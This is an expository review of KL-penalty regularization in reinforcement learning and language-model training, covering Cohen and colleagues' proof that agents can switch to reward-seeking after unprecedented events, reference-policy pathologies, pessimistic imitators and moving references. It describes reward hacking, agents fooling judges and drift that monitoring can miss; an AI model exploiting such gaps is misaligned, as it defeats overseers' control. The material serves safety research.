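Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. Suppose the demonstrator τ never takes a certain bad action, the imitator π0 takes it 0.5% of the time, and the agent π copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(τ‖π0) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, and KL(π‖π0) is zero. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action the demonstrator never takes. More training can reduce the 0.5%, but KL(π‖τ) stays infinite unless the imitator's probability of taking the bad action reaches exactly zero.

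The agent in this proof only repeats the imitator's mistake. If the bad action earns reward, the agent has a reason to amplify it. When the imitator takes the bad action once in a thousand decisions, KL(τ‖π0) is 0.001 nats, but an agent with a budget of 2 nats can take it 39% of the time.

The divergence that matters is KL(π‖τ), but *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that computing it would require the demonstrator's action probabilities, which the learner does not have. Demonstrations are samples from τ, so they are enough to estimate how well another policy predicts the demonstrator. The paper therefore trains its agent to reduce the reversed divergence, KL(τ‖π), which barely penalizes new behaviour.

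A small KL(τ‖π0) limits how far the agent's return can fall below the expert's. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) considers an expert τ whose return is close to the best possible. The agent could always copy this expert and incur a penalty of c·KL(τ‖π0), so the best policy under the penalty must earn at least the expert's return minus that amount. The paper also proves that the divergence shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. These results do not limit how often the agent does things the expert would not do.

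For problems with few states, the paper's imitator adds one imaginary observation of each action, as Distral's grid-world experiment does. Suppose there are four actions, and the expert took the same one on all 1,000 visits to a state. The imitator gives each of the other actions a probability of 1/1,004, so an agent that is certain to take one of them has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator in that state. In a state that no demonstration reached, the imitator gives every action a probability of 1/4, so the divergence for an agent certain of any action is only 1.4 nats. If the expert never visits that state, it adds nothing to KL(τ‖π0), however bad the imitator's fit is there, but the agent may still visit it.

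### Simple behaviour in unprecedented situations

A more careful imitator may not close this gap. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis, in this case about how the demonstrator chooses actions. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. Programs gain weight when they predict the demonstrations well, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

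The proof shows that this imitator always keeps some weight on a policy that pursues reward:

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator, and any event E that has never happened.
2. Write a twin program that behaves like the first until E happens, and from then on follows a policy with near-maximal reward.
3. The twin needs Δ extra bits to describe E, the reward function and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small fixed amount of code. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
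4. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no demonstration can favour one over the other.
5. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
6. The log-ratio between the two policies never exceeds Δ·ln 2, so the agent can adopt the reward-seeking policy for at most about 0.69Δ nats.

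This is the total KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life. If Δ is 100 bits, the total is at most 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. A KL penalty with weight c therefore does little to deter switching if the rewards continue. Ignoring discounting, an agent that gains 0.01c per action by switching offsets a penalty of 69c after 6,900 actions.

The agent also doesn't need to use any of its KL budget early. It can copy the reference policy, which adds no KL divergence, until something unprecedented happens, and then switch. A total budget well below the KL divergence the switch requires could still prevent the switch, but Cohen and colleagues conclude that the budget would have to be fairly tight.

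More training data hardly raises this bound. The number of demonstrations does not appear in it, and matters only because simple events are less likely to be unprecedented after a long history. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented when it happens, and that some enormous values of T, such as ten to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite huge datasets.

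The theorem does not prove that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues support that separate premise with earlier work on misspecified rewards and with the argument that a capable agent could take control of the process that determines its reward. People would welcome the switch if the reward function captured everything they cared about.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse, because a cap on that distance lets only reward-maximizing actions become more likely. If the best policy within the cap had raised the probability of an inferior action, moving a little of that probability to a better action would not increase the total distance from the reference, because the decrease at the inferior action would be at least as large as any increase at the better one. The new policy would stay within the cap and earn more reward, so the first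 policy could not have been the best.

For example, suppose a trusted policy produces a bad outcome once in a million decisions, and a faulty reward ranks that outcome highest. A total variation cap of 0.1 lets the agent raise the outcome's probability to just over 10%, a change with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats. If the trusted policy never produces the outcome, the cap still allows a probability of 10%, while any finite limit on KL divergence rules the outcome out. The theorem does not apply to TVPO, which uses total variation to choose its default policy but penalizes the agent with a KL divergence.

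### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, the Mixtral-8x7B base model, which its developers had trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The teacher's reward was the sentiment of each student reply, which a separate model rated from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher's words. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

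A constant penalty per token did not work well. Once the agent found a strategy with high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that enforces a total KL budget for each episode. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, then mixes its own proposed distribution with Mixtral's so that the divergence equals that amount. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

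The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, staying silent added little divergence, because Mixtral predicts that an established pattern will continue. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies into an episode. The agents with 10 nats did not have enough budget for the full switch but used almost all of it on a partial one.

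GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and chose the better teacher and the more complex or unpredictable one.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

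Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on transcripts of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents still left about the same share of their messages empty, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy behaves normally, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total divergence.

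Nobody knows the exact probabilities of human teachers' responses, so the experiment cannot measure how far the agent is from them, and Cohen and colleagues estimate it instead. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even that many real conversations have a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from. The estimate is plausible, but it depends on judgment.

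Cohen and colleagues concede that the experiment does not validate the theorem directly, because Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator over all programs and Solomonoff induction is not a realistic learning algorithm. The experiment also does not test the claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple, since silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. The resulting agent was a bad teacher but not a dangerous one. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can use a modest KL budget to push a predictive model into a simple pattern, which then needs little more divergence to continue.

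### When the imitator is overconfident

In robotics, imitators often fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied references that model each action with a Gaussian, with a neural network supplying its mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. If the agent's action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

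KL(π‖π0) = ln(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²)/(2σ0²) − 1/2.

Designers usually fit such a network by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the demonstrated actions most probable. This objective depends only on the network's outputs at states in the demonstrations, so it does not encourage high variance elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance σ0² collapsed to near zero away from the demonstrations, which means the reference policy puts almost all its probability near a single action in states where no data supports that action.

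A small variance makes the penalty very large. If the agent and the reference have equal variances and their means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats with a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats with a variance of 0.001. The penalty's pull on an action is c times the action's distance from μ0, divided by σ0², so at a distance of 0.5 it rises from 50c to 500c. The agent's updates then consist mostly of large corrections towards an arbitrary action.

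To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose average actions achieved 60% of the best performance and changed only its variance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and gradients grew sharply, and returns levelled off or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the reference still pulled the agent towards poor actions in unfamiliar states. The variance has to grow with distance from the demonstrations, so Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which makes predictions by comparing a new state with every recorded one. It predicts the expert's action with a small variance near the demonstrations and returns to a large variance far from them.

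The new reference matched or beat the other methods on all five simulated tasks. It had 15 demonstrations on three walking and running tasks and 25 on two tasks with a robot hand. The hand learned to open a door in 90% of attempts within 100,000 steps, while AWAC, an earlier method, needed four times as many. On one running task, a single demonstration worked as well as 15.

Another test compared references that had the same average actions but took their variances from different models. The average actions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from the Gaussian process, the trained agent succeeded almost every time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, it never succeeded more than about 20% of the time and eventually got worse. The agent therefore needed good uncertainty estimates, not just better imitation. Rudner and colleagues call the extra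 computing time modest, though with 15,000 recorded steps each round of training took almost four times as long.

### Two failures in unfamiliar situations

The two diagnoses, too much doubt and too much confidence, are compatible because they describe different imitators. A single network fitted by maximum likelihood can become certain of one action where it has no data, which stops the agent from learning better actions. A Bayesian average over many hypotheses gives some probability to many actions, so the agent can choose a bad one with little KL penalty. In both cases, the reference's probabilities in unfamiliar situations are a poor guide to what the demonstrator would do.

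Correcting the reference policy's overconfidence can weaken its restraint on the agent. Suppose that in an unfamiliar state the agent's policy centers on a harmful action one unit from the reference's average action, and both policies have the same standard deviation. The KL divergence is 50 nats if that standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.5 nats if a Gaussian process widens it to 1. Rudner and colleagues want the agent to have this freedom because it encourages exploration where the expert left no guidance. It is useful when the reward is accurate, as in their tasks, but risky otherwise. Collapsed variance is not a safeguard either, because it holds the agent to the reference's average action, which may itself be harmful.

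*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns of a similar problem in models that predict how the world will respond. Maximum likelihood sometimes makes these models overconfident, and an optimizer can then find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. The paper recommends a Bayesian treatment of uncertainty. This is not enough for a reference policy, because its safety also depends on how designers turn the remaining uncertainty into action probabilities. If they average over hypotheses about the demonstrator, the reference policy gives probability to actions the real demonstrator might never take, and the KL penalty can then allow the agent to take them.

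### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues' proposed fix replaces the average with a minimum, an approach from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

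In this example, three models have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α is 0.05, so all three count as plausible.

| Robot's action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward | 90% | 80% | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Stop | 10% | 20% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Leave the marked area | 0% | 0% | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 40% |

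With the average, one doubtful model is enough to give leaving the marked area a 3% probability, which an optimizer could amplify. The pessimistic rule rules out an action if even one plausible model excludes it.

The guarantee follows in one line. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the minimum can never exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Every log-ratio between the agent and the reference is then at least as large as the log-ratio between the agent and the demonstrator, so

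KL(π‖π0) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

Any agent within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator, and the event bound applies with the demonstrator's own q. An action that the demonstrator never takes also has zero probability under the reference.

The condition holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the demonstrator's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, α must be below one in a hundred million. The imitator must then consider a great many unlikely models, whose predictions will often differ.

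When the models disagree, an agent that may not ask for help can't avoid a KL penalty. In the example, the three actions have a total probability of 60%, so even the closest possible policy has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, at each such step. If the models disagreed about everything, the divergence would be infinite whatever the agent did. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and, ideally, hand the decision to a person. In unfamiliar situations this reference penalizes the agent heavily, much as the overconfident networks do, but the agent can ask for help instead of taking an arbitrary action.

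The imitator needs less help as it gains experience. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over an unlimited lifetime, which still allows a slow decline. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), for example, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

They also ran a small simulation in which the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves once the recommendations clearly do not follow the right pattern. The imitator considered about half a million models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three eighths of the steps require a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

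A pessimistic imitator can work through half a million models but not all possible programs, and large neural networks don't come with a list of plausible alternatives. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described approximating the imitator with a practical amount of computation as an open problem, so they could not test it as a reference policy. They suggest a group of separately trained models as a possible first step, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could occur unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis. Rudner and colleagues' results support this caution, since ensembles did not fully prevent overconfidence away from the demonstrations. If every model in the group wrongly gives the same action a high probability, the minimum will be too high as well. The 2025 version of Cohen and colleagues' paper still presents the pessimistic imitator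 as a theoretical alternative.

### Ceilings, consensus and doubtful rewards

Guaranteeing that the agent stays close to the demonstrator also limits what it can achieve. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the plan in the paper by Cohen and colleagues works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards can probably also extrapolate what normal behaviour would be. A third thought that rewards extrapolate further than normal behaviour, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. The objection is reasonable, and Cohen and colleagues largely accept it. They expect their approach to allow decent superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

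In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study agents that can make irreversible mistakes. Their agent asks a mentor for help and applies the answers to similar states. They prove that its average shortfall in reward and average number of questions per step both approach zero over time. The result depends on transferring knowledge between similar states, not on a KL penalty.

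*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a practical relative of the pessimistic imitator. Its method combines k models, at least s of which are safe, without requiring the safe ones to be identified. A randomly chosen model generates an output. The method accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, the method returns no output. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models.

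Kalai and colleagues do not use this method as a reference for reinforcement learning, but their bound suggests that an agent kept close to the combined policy would also be close to the average of the safe models. No output can be more than R times as likely under the combined policy as under that average, so an agent within B nats of the combined policy would be within B + ln R nats of the average. With R = 4, the added term is only 1.4 nats. However, even harmless language models can give very different probabilities to the same long text, in which case the method would decline to answer almost every time.

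Designers can also apply pessimism to the reward. A reward model predicts how people would rate a language model's answers, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains one to give cautious estimates. With an ordinary reward model, a policy trained without a KL penalty exploited errors in the predicted ratings and performed badly. With the pessimistic one, the policy did better without the penalty than with it, despite ending up far from the reference. Such a policy can be good, but at that distance the event bound offers almost no protection, and safety depends on whether the reward model's estimates are cautious where they need to be.

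## Moving reference models in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the usual reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from just before that training, as in the Mixtral experiment. This starting model has usually already learned to imitate example answers. A reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores what the policy writes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers add a KL penalty because a policy that only maximizes the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model scores only the finished answer, while the penalty applies at each token.

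In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this penalty on school mathematics problems, where it helped only when the policy could fool the source of the reward. In one version, another language model, given the correct solution, judged the answers. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters and no penalty learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a fixed penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. In the other version, a program checked the final answer and its format. The same model reached 72.4% with the penalty and 72.9% without it, while a smaller model reached 44.2% with the penalty and 52.1% without it.

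Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the developers of Kimi kept it to stabilize training. Other researchers kept the penalty but updated the reference model during training, so that the penalty would add stability without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

### Resets and running averages

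Elastic Reset, from 2023, moves the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. From time to time it sets the policy back to this average, and then sets the average back to the starting model:

θ ← θ_avg, then θ_avg ← θ_start.

The second step keeps pulling the policy towards its starting weights. Suppose that training pushes steadily in one direction and that the starting weights still make up half of the average at each reset. If the policy begins a cycle at distance x from the starting weights and covers an average distance m during the cycle, it begins the next one at distance (x + m)/2. Over many cycles this distance settles at m, so the policy stops drifting away.

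TR-DPO, first released in 2024, moves the reference forward. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO tries to increase the margin

s = c · [ ln(π(better)/π0(better)) − ln(π(worse)/π0(worse)) ],

and a pair's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + eˢ). A pair with a margin of 4 has an influence of only 0.018. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suspected that this fading signal lets a known fault persist. DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely, which shifts probability to answers outside the data, and training then struggles to reverse the shift. Copying the policy into the reference returns every margin to zero and every influence to 0.5. It also lets the policy widen the same gap all over again.

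Their method has two versions. The soft update blends the policy into the reference after every step, and the hard update copies it every τ steps:

soft: θ0 ← a·θ + (1 − a)·θ0

hard: θ0 ← θ.

In tests on summarizing online posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the soft update worked best with a = 0.6. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to ordinary DPO's in 46.6% of comparisons and DPO's in 41.2%. With a = 0.6, the starting model makes up only about 0.01% of the reference after ten steps. Results were much worse when the reference followed the trained model too closely. With a = 0.8, the soft update won 19.0% of comparisons and lost 75.4%, and copying the trained model into the reference every 64 steps did much worse than copying it every 512.

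Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The versions with a moving reference got higher ratings for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The ratings used 150 provocative examples from a dialogue dataset in which people had already preferred harmless answers. These results suggest that moving the reference need not erode a behaviour that training rewards, but they are weaker evidence about caution that the training data do not cover.

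WARP, also from 2024, uses a running average of the policy's weights as the reference, updated by θ0 ← η·θ0 + (1 − η)·θ, where η is the share of the old average that each update keeps. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) describe WARP as a forerunner of their method and note that Elastic Reset keeps a similar average but does not use it as the reference.

In 2025, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) introduced hard resets to the training of reasoning models, replacing the reference with the current policy when the reward stopped improving. According to Ackermann and colleagues, this was meant to stop the KL term from dominating the objective. Galashov and colleagues had earlier tried a similar scheme with a simulated robot.

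### Do resets encourage reward hacking?

Ackermann and colleagues show that, as in Distral's single-task case, k completed rounds weaken the penalty as much as dividing its weight by k. In theory, resetting the reference model should therefore let the policy move further and exploit the reward model more.

To test this with a known true reward, they used a large reward model to judge summaries. This model also labelled the training data for a second, imperfect reward model, which was used to train the policies. The table shows how often the large model scored a policy's summary above a reference summary. GRPO, the training algorithm here, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt.

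| Model | Before training | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model helped greatly in three of the four models. In the smallest Pythia model, no fixed penalty weight could match the resets, although the theory treats a reset as equivalent to a smaller weight. The result must therefore depend on the path training takes as well as on its theoretical end point.

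Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to training for many more steps between the reward levelling off and the next reset, which lets the policy settle where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. In such flat regions, the imperfect reward model agreed better with the true one, so the next round had a better starting point. Resetting as soon as progress stalls, as ProRL does, may miss part of this benefit. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that penalizing steep gradients directly, which has a similar effect, could favour a flat region where the reward model is wrong.

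The advantage was less clear when they trained general assistants on another dataset. With resets, three sizes of Qwen 2.5 won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference. In repeated runs with the middle size, the direct penalty on gradients clearly beat resets when the reward model was weak, but resets did slightly better when it was strong. DPO also gained little from a moving reference on the summaries. It did slightly worse with the Pythia models and slightly better with Qwen, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found larger gains.

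These results count against the prediction that moving the reference always increases reward hacking. But they concern average quality, and a policy can write better summaries on average while giving a rare kind of bad answer more often.

### A reference that trails the policy

Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights, which lags behind the policy. They also derive equations for the distance between the two, which can be used to compare a moving reference with a fixed one.

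Consider a single direction in the space of weights. Let θ be the policy's position, θ0 the reference's, and δ = θ − θ0 the lag between them. The learning rate α sets the size of each step, and g is the gradient of the reward. For small lags the KL divergence is about λδ²/2, where λ measures how sensitive the policy's behaviour is to this direction. Each step then makes two changes:

θ ← θ + αg − αcλ·δ

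θ0 ← η·θ0 + (1 − η)·θ,

where the second line uses the policy's position before the step. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new lag,

δ ← (η − αcλ)·δ + αg.

If the gradient stays constant, the lag settles at the value that this update leaves unchanged, δ = αg/(1 − η + αcλ). Putting this value into the first line gives the policy's lasting speed:

speed = αg · (1 − η)/(1 − η + αcλ).

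Without a penalty, the speed would be αg. A fixed reference has η = 1, so the lasting speed is zero. The policy moves away from the reference until the penalty balances the reward, then stops. With a moving reference, η is below 1 and the speed never reaches zero. For αcλ = 0.1 and η = 0.99, the lasting speed is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, of the unpenalized speed.

With the fixed reference, the policy stops at a distance of 10 unpenalized steps from where it began, whereas with the moving one it is 99 steps away after 1,000 updates and still going. But it is only 9.1 steps from its current reference, so the KL divergence from that reference is about 17% lower than in the fixed case. A developer who monitored only this divergence would see a steady, slightly smaller penalty and miss the drift, which monitoring the divergence from the original model would reveal.

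In their experiments, Zhang and Ba updated the average only once every ten steps. With the same values, this cuts the lasting speed to about 1%, so the same drift takes about ten times as long.

In practice, the reward's gradient changes as the policy learns, so fixed and moving references lead to different final policies. With a fixed reference, the policy settles where g = cλδ, before the reward peaks. With a moving reference, the policy can settle only when the lag is zero, which requires the reward's gradient to be zero too. It therefore moves toward a peak of the reward, whether or not that peak reflects what people want. This is the single-task case of Distral, with small continuous updates instead of separate rounds.

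Slowing the policy can still prevent sudden failures. The lag equation is stable as long as αcλ is below 1 + η, and Zhang and Ba needed a small KL penalty to keep training from collapsing when they adjusted all the weights.

### How much the moving average contributed

The experiments combined the moving reference with a new way to estimate the KL divergence. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 possible tokens, so storing every probability at every position takes a lot of memory. Most methods estimate the divergence from the one token the policy sampled. Zhang and Ba instead calculate the terms exactly for a few dozen of the most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sample.

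On competition-level mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, against 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. The average over six problem sets rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct also improved, which suggests that the policy had not simply narrowed to a few solutions.

A second set of tests separates the two changes. In these tests, a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search engine. One of the seven question sets, HotpotQA, requires facts from more than one document.

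| Training method | HotpotQA | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| With the moving reference | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| With the new estimate of KL(π‖π0) as well | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| The same, plus a term that spreads probability to less likely tokens | 45.6% | 42.5% |
| With the moving reference and the new estimate of KL(π0‖π) | 45.8% | 42.3% |

The moving reference accounts for 4.8 of the 16.1 points gained on HotpotQA. Most of the rest came from the new estimator, but only when it used the reversed divergence or was combined with the extra spreading term. Zhang and Ba also varied η while using the new estimator, and η = 0.99 did better than a fixed reference.

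The reversed divergence, KL(π0‖π), is the weaker safeguard against new behaviour, and many developers may already be using it unknowingly. Zhang and Ba show that the estimator in standard GRPO gives the correct value for KL(π‖π0) but updates the policy using the gradient of KL(π0‖π). The divergence recorded in a training log can therefore differ from the one used to update the policy.

WARP averaged 10.6% in the search tests, far worse than plain GRPO. Zhang and Ba attribute this to how WARP applies the penalty. It penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, while their own method penalizes each token only for its own divergence. They argue that WARP's approach does not help when answers are long and rewards are reliable. However, of the two, only WARP's approach matches the event bound, which depends on the total divergence over a run. A penalty on only the current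 token's divergence does not discourage an early choice that leads to large departures later.

The gains were on questions with known answers, so the reward largely measured what the researchers wanted. Letting the policy keep moving therefore helped. The tests do not show what the same policy would learn if the reward contained a serious mistake.

### The frozen model as an editor

A frozen model can also guide training without acting as a fixed target. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, ask the starting model to edit the policy's answers:

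1. The policy answers a question.
2. The frozen starting model receives the question and the answer, with instructions to copy whatever is right and correct the rest with as few changes as possible.
3. The same reward function scores both the answer and the edit.
4. If the edit scores higher, supervised learning trains the policy to produce it. Otherwise the algorithm discards the edit.

The policy also trains with ordinary reinforcement learning. When its answer is good, the editor copies it and the constraint nearly disappears. In one programming example, the editor fixed an indexing error, which raised the score from −0.3 to the maximum of 1. Each edit starts from the policy's latest answer, so the target moves with the policy even though the editor's weights never change.

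Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming problems in three ways. With the editor, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model rose together throughout training. With a fixed KL penalty, both levelled off early. With neither, the reward at first improved and then collapsed, while the divergence rose sharply. To bring out such differences, they had raised the learning rate until the run with a fixed penalty began to collapse, tuned the penalty until that run was stable, and then used the same settings with the editor.

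A test on separate programming benchmarks gives better evidence that the method improves real ability. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.2% of the problems before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO, a strong recent algorithm, and 33.0% after training with DAPO and the editor. Adding the editor made training take 48% longer. By the end of training, the editor was improving fewer than 10% of the answers.

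For dialogue, the reported measures are the reward and the divergence. The reward came from the same learned model used to train the policy, so it would have risen in the same way if the policy had learned to exploit that model. The experiment shows that the editor prevented collapse into incoherent text, but not that it prevented reward hacking.

Because of the filter in the last step, the editor does little to correct for a faulty reward. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery, and the policy has learned to open every answer with a compliment. If the frozen model deletes the compliment, the algorithm discards the edit because it scores lower, whereas the policy learns from edits that add flattery. In the programming task, the editor even receives the score and an explanation of how to raise it. The starting model's judgment can therefore influence the policy only where it agrees with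 the reward. The filter is useful in practice because the editor makes more answers worse as the policy becomes better than the editor, and without the filter these edits held back training.

### What a fixed reference preserves

Task scores cannot show whether a policy has kept habits that the reward ignores. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied this question for fixed references. If two answers A and B earn exactly the same reward, the factor exp(r/c) in the optimal policy is the same for both and cancels out:

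π(A)/π(B) = π0(A)/π0(B).

This holds for every positive penalty weight, however small. If the starting model includes a useful warning in nine out of ten answers, and the reward does not depend on whether the warning appears, the optimal policy also includes it in nine out of ten answers, even if the rest of its behaviour has changed greatly.

Li and colleagues checked whether training reaches this optimum. They first taught small networks to predict artificial sequences of symbols, then rewarded them equally for choosing any symbol from the correct class. Within each class, the original networks preferred some symbols depending on what had come before. With a penalty weight of at least 0.04, the trained networks reproduced these preferences almost exactly. Without a penalty, they settled on one symbol per class and ignored the earlier context. For GRPO, the shift between these two outcomes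 occurred somewhere between weights of 0.003 and 0.02, so in practice a very small weight may not preserve the preferences.

After the preferences were lost, Li and colleagues could still read most of the relevant information from the networks' internal activity, although it no longer affected which symbol the networks chose. A test of what a model represents could therefore miss that the model has stopped acting on that information.

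In a similar exercise with two Qwen3 language models, the preferences grew ten to twenty times stronger without a KL penalty. With a penalty, they first overshot and then returned to their original level. This took up to 1,000 steps with a penalty weight of at least 0.3, and up to 10,000 steps in a run with a weight of 0.04. The exercise used streams of letters, and the size of the effect in ordinary training has not been measured. The effect matters because, according to Li and colleagues, most current training recipes use no KL penalty.

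They did not test moving references, but their formula suggests two ways in which a moving reference would protect such habits less well. First, mistakes can build up. In the ideal case a reset does no harm, because the policy that becomes the new reference has the same odds between A and B as the old one. But real training overshoots, and a fixed reference brings the policy back. If each round increased the log-odds by 10% and the reference then reset, a three-to-one preference would become seventeen to one after ten rounds.

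Second, rewards are seldom exactly equal. Suppose the reward model scores answers without the warning 0.1c higher. With a fixed reference, the odds in favour of the warning fall only from 9:1 to about 8:1. After 50 rounds with resets, the difference has been applied 50 times, and the odds are more than 16:1 against the warning. A moving reference therefore protects a habit only if it has no effect on the reward, whereas a fixed reference also protects habits that have a small effect.

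A fixed reference can preserve only the behaviours it already has. Developers sometimes compress a large model into a smaller one by distillation before training it on people's preferences, and then use the small model as the reference. (This differs from distilling specialists into one model, which aims to combine skills.) Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that compression removes rare behaviours, which are then hard to recover because the policy seldom tries them and the KL penalty is large when it does.

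Experiments compared training on the reward before and after compression, using artificial data with eight clusters, only one of which earned the full reward, and small SmolLM2 language models. In both cases, training on the reward first gave higher rewards and more consistent results. With the language models, the model trained on the reward had 360 million parameters when this training came first and 135 million when it came second, so the larger model's extra capacity may explain part of the gain.

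Under the formula for the optimal policy, a rare behaviour's starting probability can matter a great deal. If a behaviour is worth 10c more than the alternatives and the reference produces it once in a thousand answers, the best policy produces it 96% of the time. If compression has reduced it to once in a million, the best policy produces it only 2% of the time. That reduction is harmful when the behaviour is a good one, such as recognizing an unusual emergency, but it gives protection when a faulty reward overrates something harmful. A moving reference removes the difference whether the behaviour is good or harmful. After one reset and a second round of training, the policy that started at one in a million produces the behaviour 99.8% of the time.

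## What the cases share: how much restraint survives

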